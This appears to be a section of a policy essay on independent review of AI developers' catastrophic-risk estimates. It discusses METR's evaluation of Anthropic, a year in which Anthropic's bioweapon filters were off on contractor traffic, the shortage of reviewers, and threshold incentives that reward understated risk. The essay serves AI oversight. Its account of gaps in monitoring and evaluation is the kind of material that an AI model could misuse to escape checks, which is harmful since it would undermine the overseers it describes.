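The most important difference between reviewing AI risk estimates and reviewing hurricane models is that an AI developer affects the risk it estimates and sells the product that poses it. The developer decides how capable its system is and which safeguards to use, and a high risk estimate could stop the system's release. A hurricane model vendor has no influence over hurricanes, and it can still earn money from a model that gives high losses.

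In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even sincerely worried executives would find it hard to be neutral about an estimate that could delay their main product.

Reviewers therefore need their own evidence as well as the developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of a trial in which METR itself assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic has since promised such access, and Amodei writes that the evaluators have begun work. Evaluators with nearly the same access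 as employees could carry out a use test like the one for European insurers. They would still depend on the developer for most of the data, so they would not be fully independent.

Amodei argues that developers' choices change the risk of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A developer should therefore estimate the risk both with and without its safeguards, as in the specimen file, instead of giving a single probability. Developers' control over the risk also gives reviewers an option that they don't have with hurricanes, which nobody can make rarer. If a commission finds an AI system too dangerous, it can require stronger safeguards before release.

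### Approval can give false assurance

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms the company used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside companies had vetted these people, and the lapse doesn't show that anyone received dangerous help.

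METR began its review of Anthropic's February report while the filters were still off. It examined only the section on automated research, not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said so. But someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report could have assumed an outsider had checked the filters.

A commission can reduce this danger by listing the parts that nobody reviewed at the top of its finding. Inspectors should test how well safeguards work when switched on, and also check that they are running on all the traffic they are supposed to cover, including internal and contractors' traffic. It is also useful to give approvals an expiry date. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", so an approval from February with no expiry date would have been out of date by then.

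Some people will treat any approval as proof of safety, even if it states its limits. But without a review, they would have only the developer's own rating.

### There are not enough reviewers

The EU code generally requires outside evaluators, but a developer can claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified one. This is understandable, since the alternative might be to block a release because no evaluator is available. But it also means the riskiest new systems, which few people know how to test, could go without an outside review.

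Developers also hire from the same small group of people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

METR needed 52 days to review part of one report, so a team working at that speed could finish seven such reviews a year. If five developers each released three major systems a year, reviewing one section of each system's report would take at least three teams, and reviewing whole reports would take many more. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. A fee on developers could fund the evaluators, and requiring reviewers to wait before joining a company they had inspected would protect their independence.

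Many of the necessary experts don't work on AI. Reviewing the weakest step in the specimen file requires engineers who know how power grids fail and recover. In a file on a biological attack, the weakest step might require public health specialists. A commission short of AI researchers could recruit these experts first and have them examine the most uncertain steps.

### Common standards can spread mistakes

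If every developer has to use the same test of its safeguards, and the test misses an easy way around them, every risk estimate will be too low. The damage could be widespread, because more than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three companies' models, according to Trout and colleagues.

Standards should therefore specify the question, the loss measure and the form of the file, but not the method. A commission could also require at least one rival estimate made by a different method. In the specimen file, the forecasters gave no steps, but they identified theft of the model as a possibility, which the detailed calculation had missed. The commission should also publish any reviewer's dissent.

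This makes estimates harder to compare, and developers may choose the method that makes them look best. A change log that separates new evidence from new methods would limit that.

### Thresholds reward low estimates

If the limit is 0.2 percent, a developer whose estimate is 0.21 percent has a strong reason to look for a correction that would lower it to 0.19 percent, and little reason to look for one that would raise it. Even an honest developer may check unwelcome figures more carefully than welcome ones.

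A charge that rises with the risk would weaken this incentive. Suppose the developer of Model X had to pay twice the expected yearly loss. Reducing its estimate from 0.21 to 0.19 percent would save the developer $3.4 million a year, which matters much less than whether it can release the system. But no payment could make up for the largest catastrophes, so a regulator still needs a limit for those.

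The limit should apply to the top of the plausible range, as it did in the reviewers' finding on Model X. If an estimate could be too low by a factor of 12, its central figure would have to be below 0.017 percent to stay within a limit of 0.2 percent. This gives developers a reason to collect better evidence, but also a reason to exaggerate their certainty. A developer that claimed a factor of only 3 could have a central figure as high as 0.067 percent. The reviewers should therefore set the range themselves, and widen it for developers whose earlier figures turned out to be too low. They can't check earlier figures for the chance of a catastrophe this way, but they can check figures for steps such as how often attackers get past the safeguards, which later tests and real incidents will help to measure.
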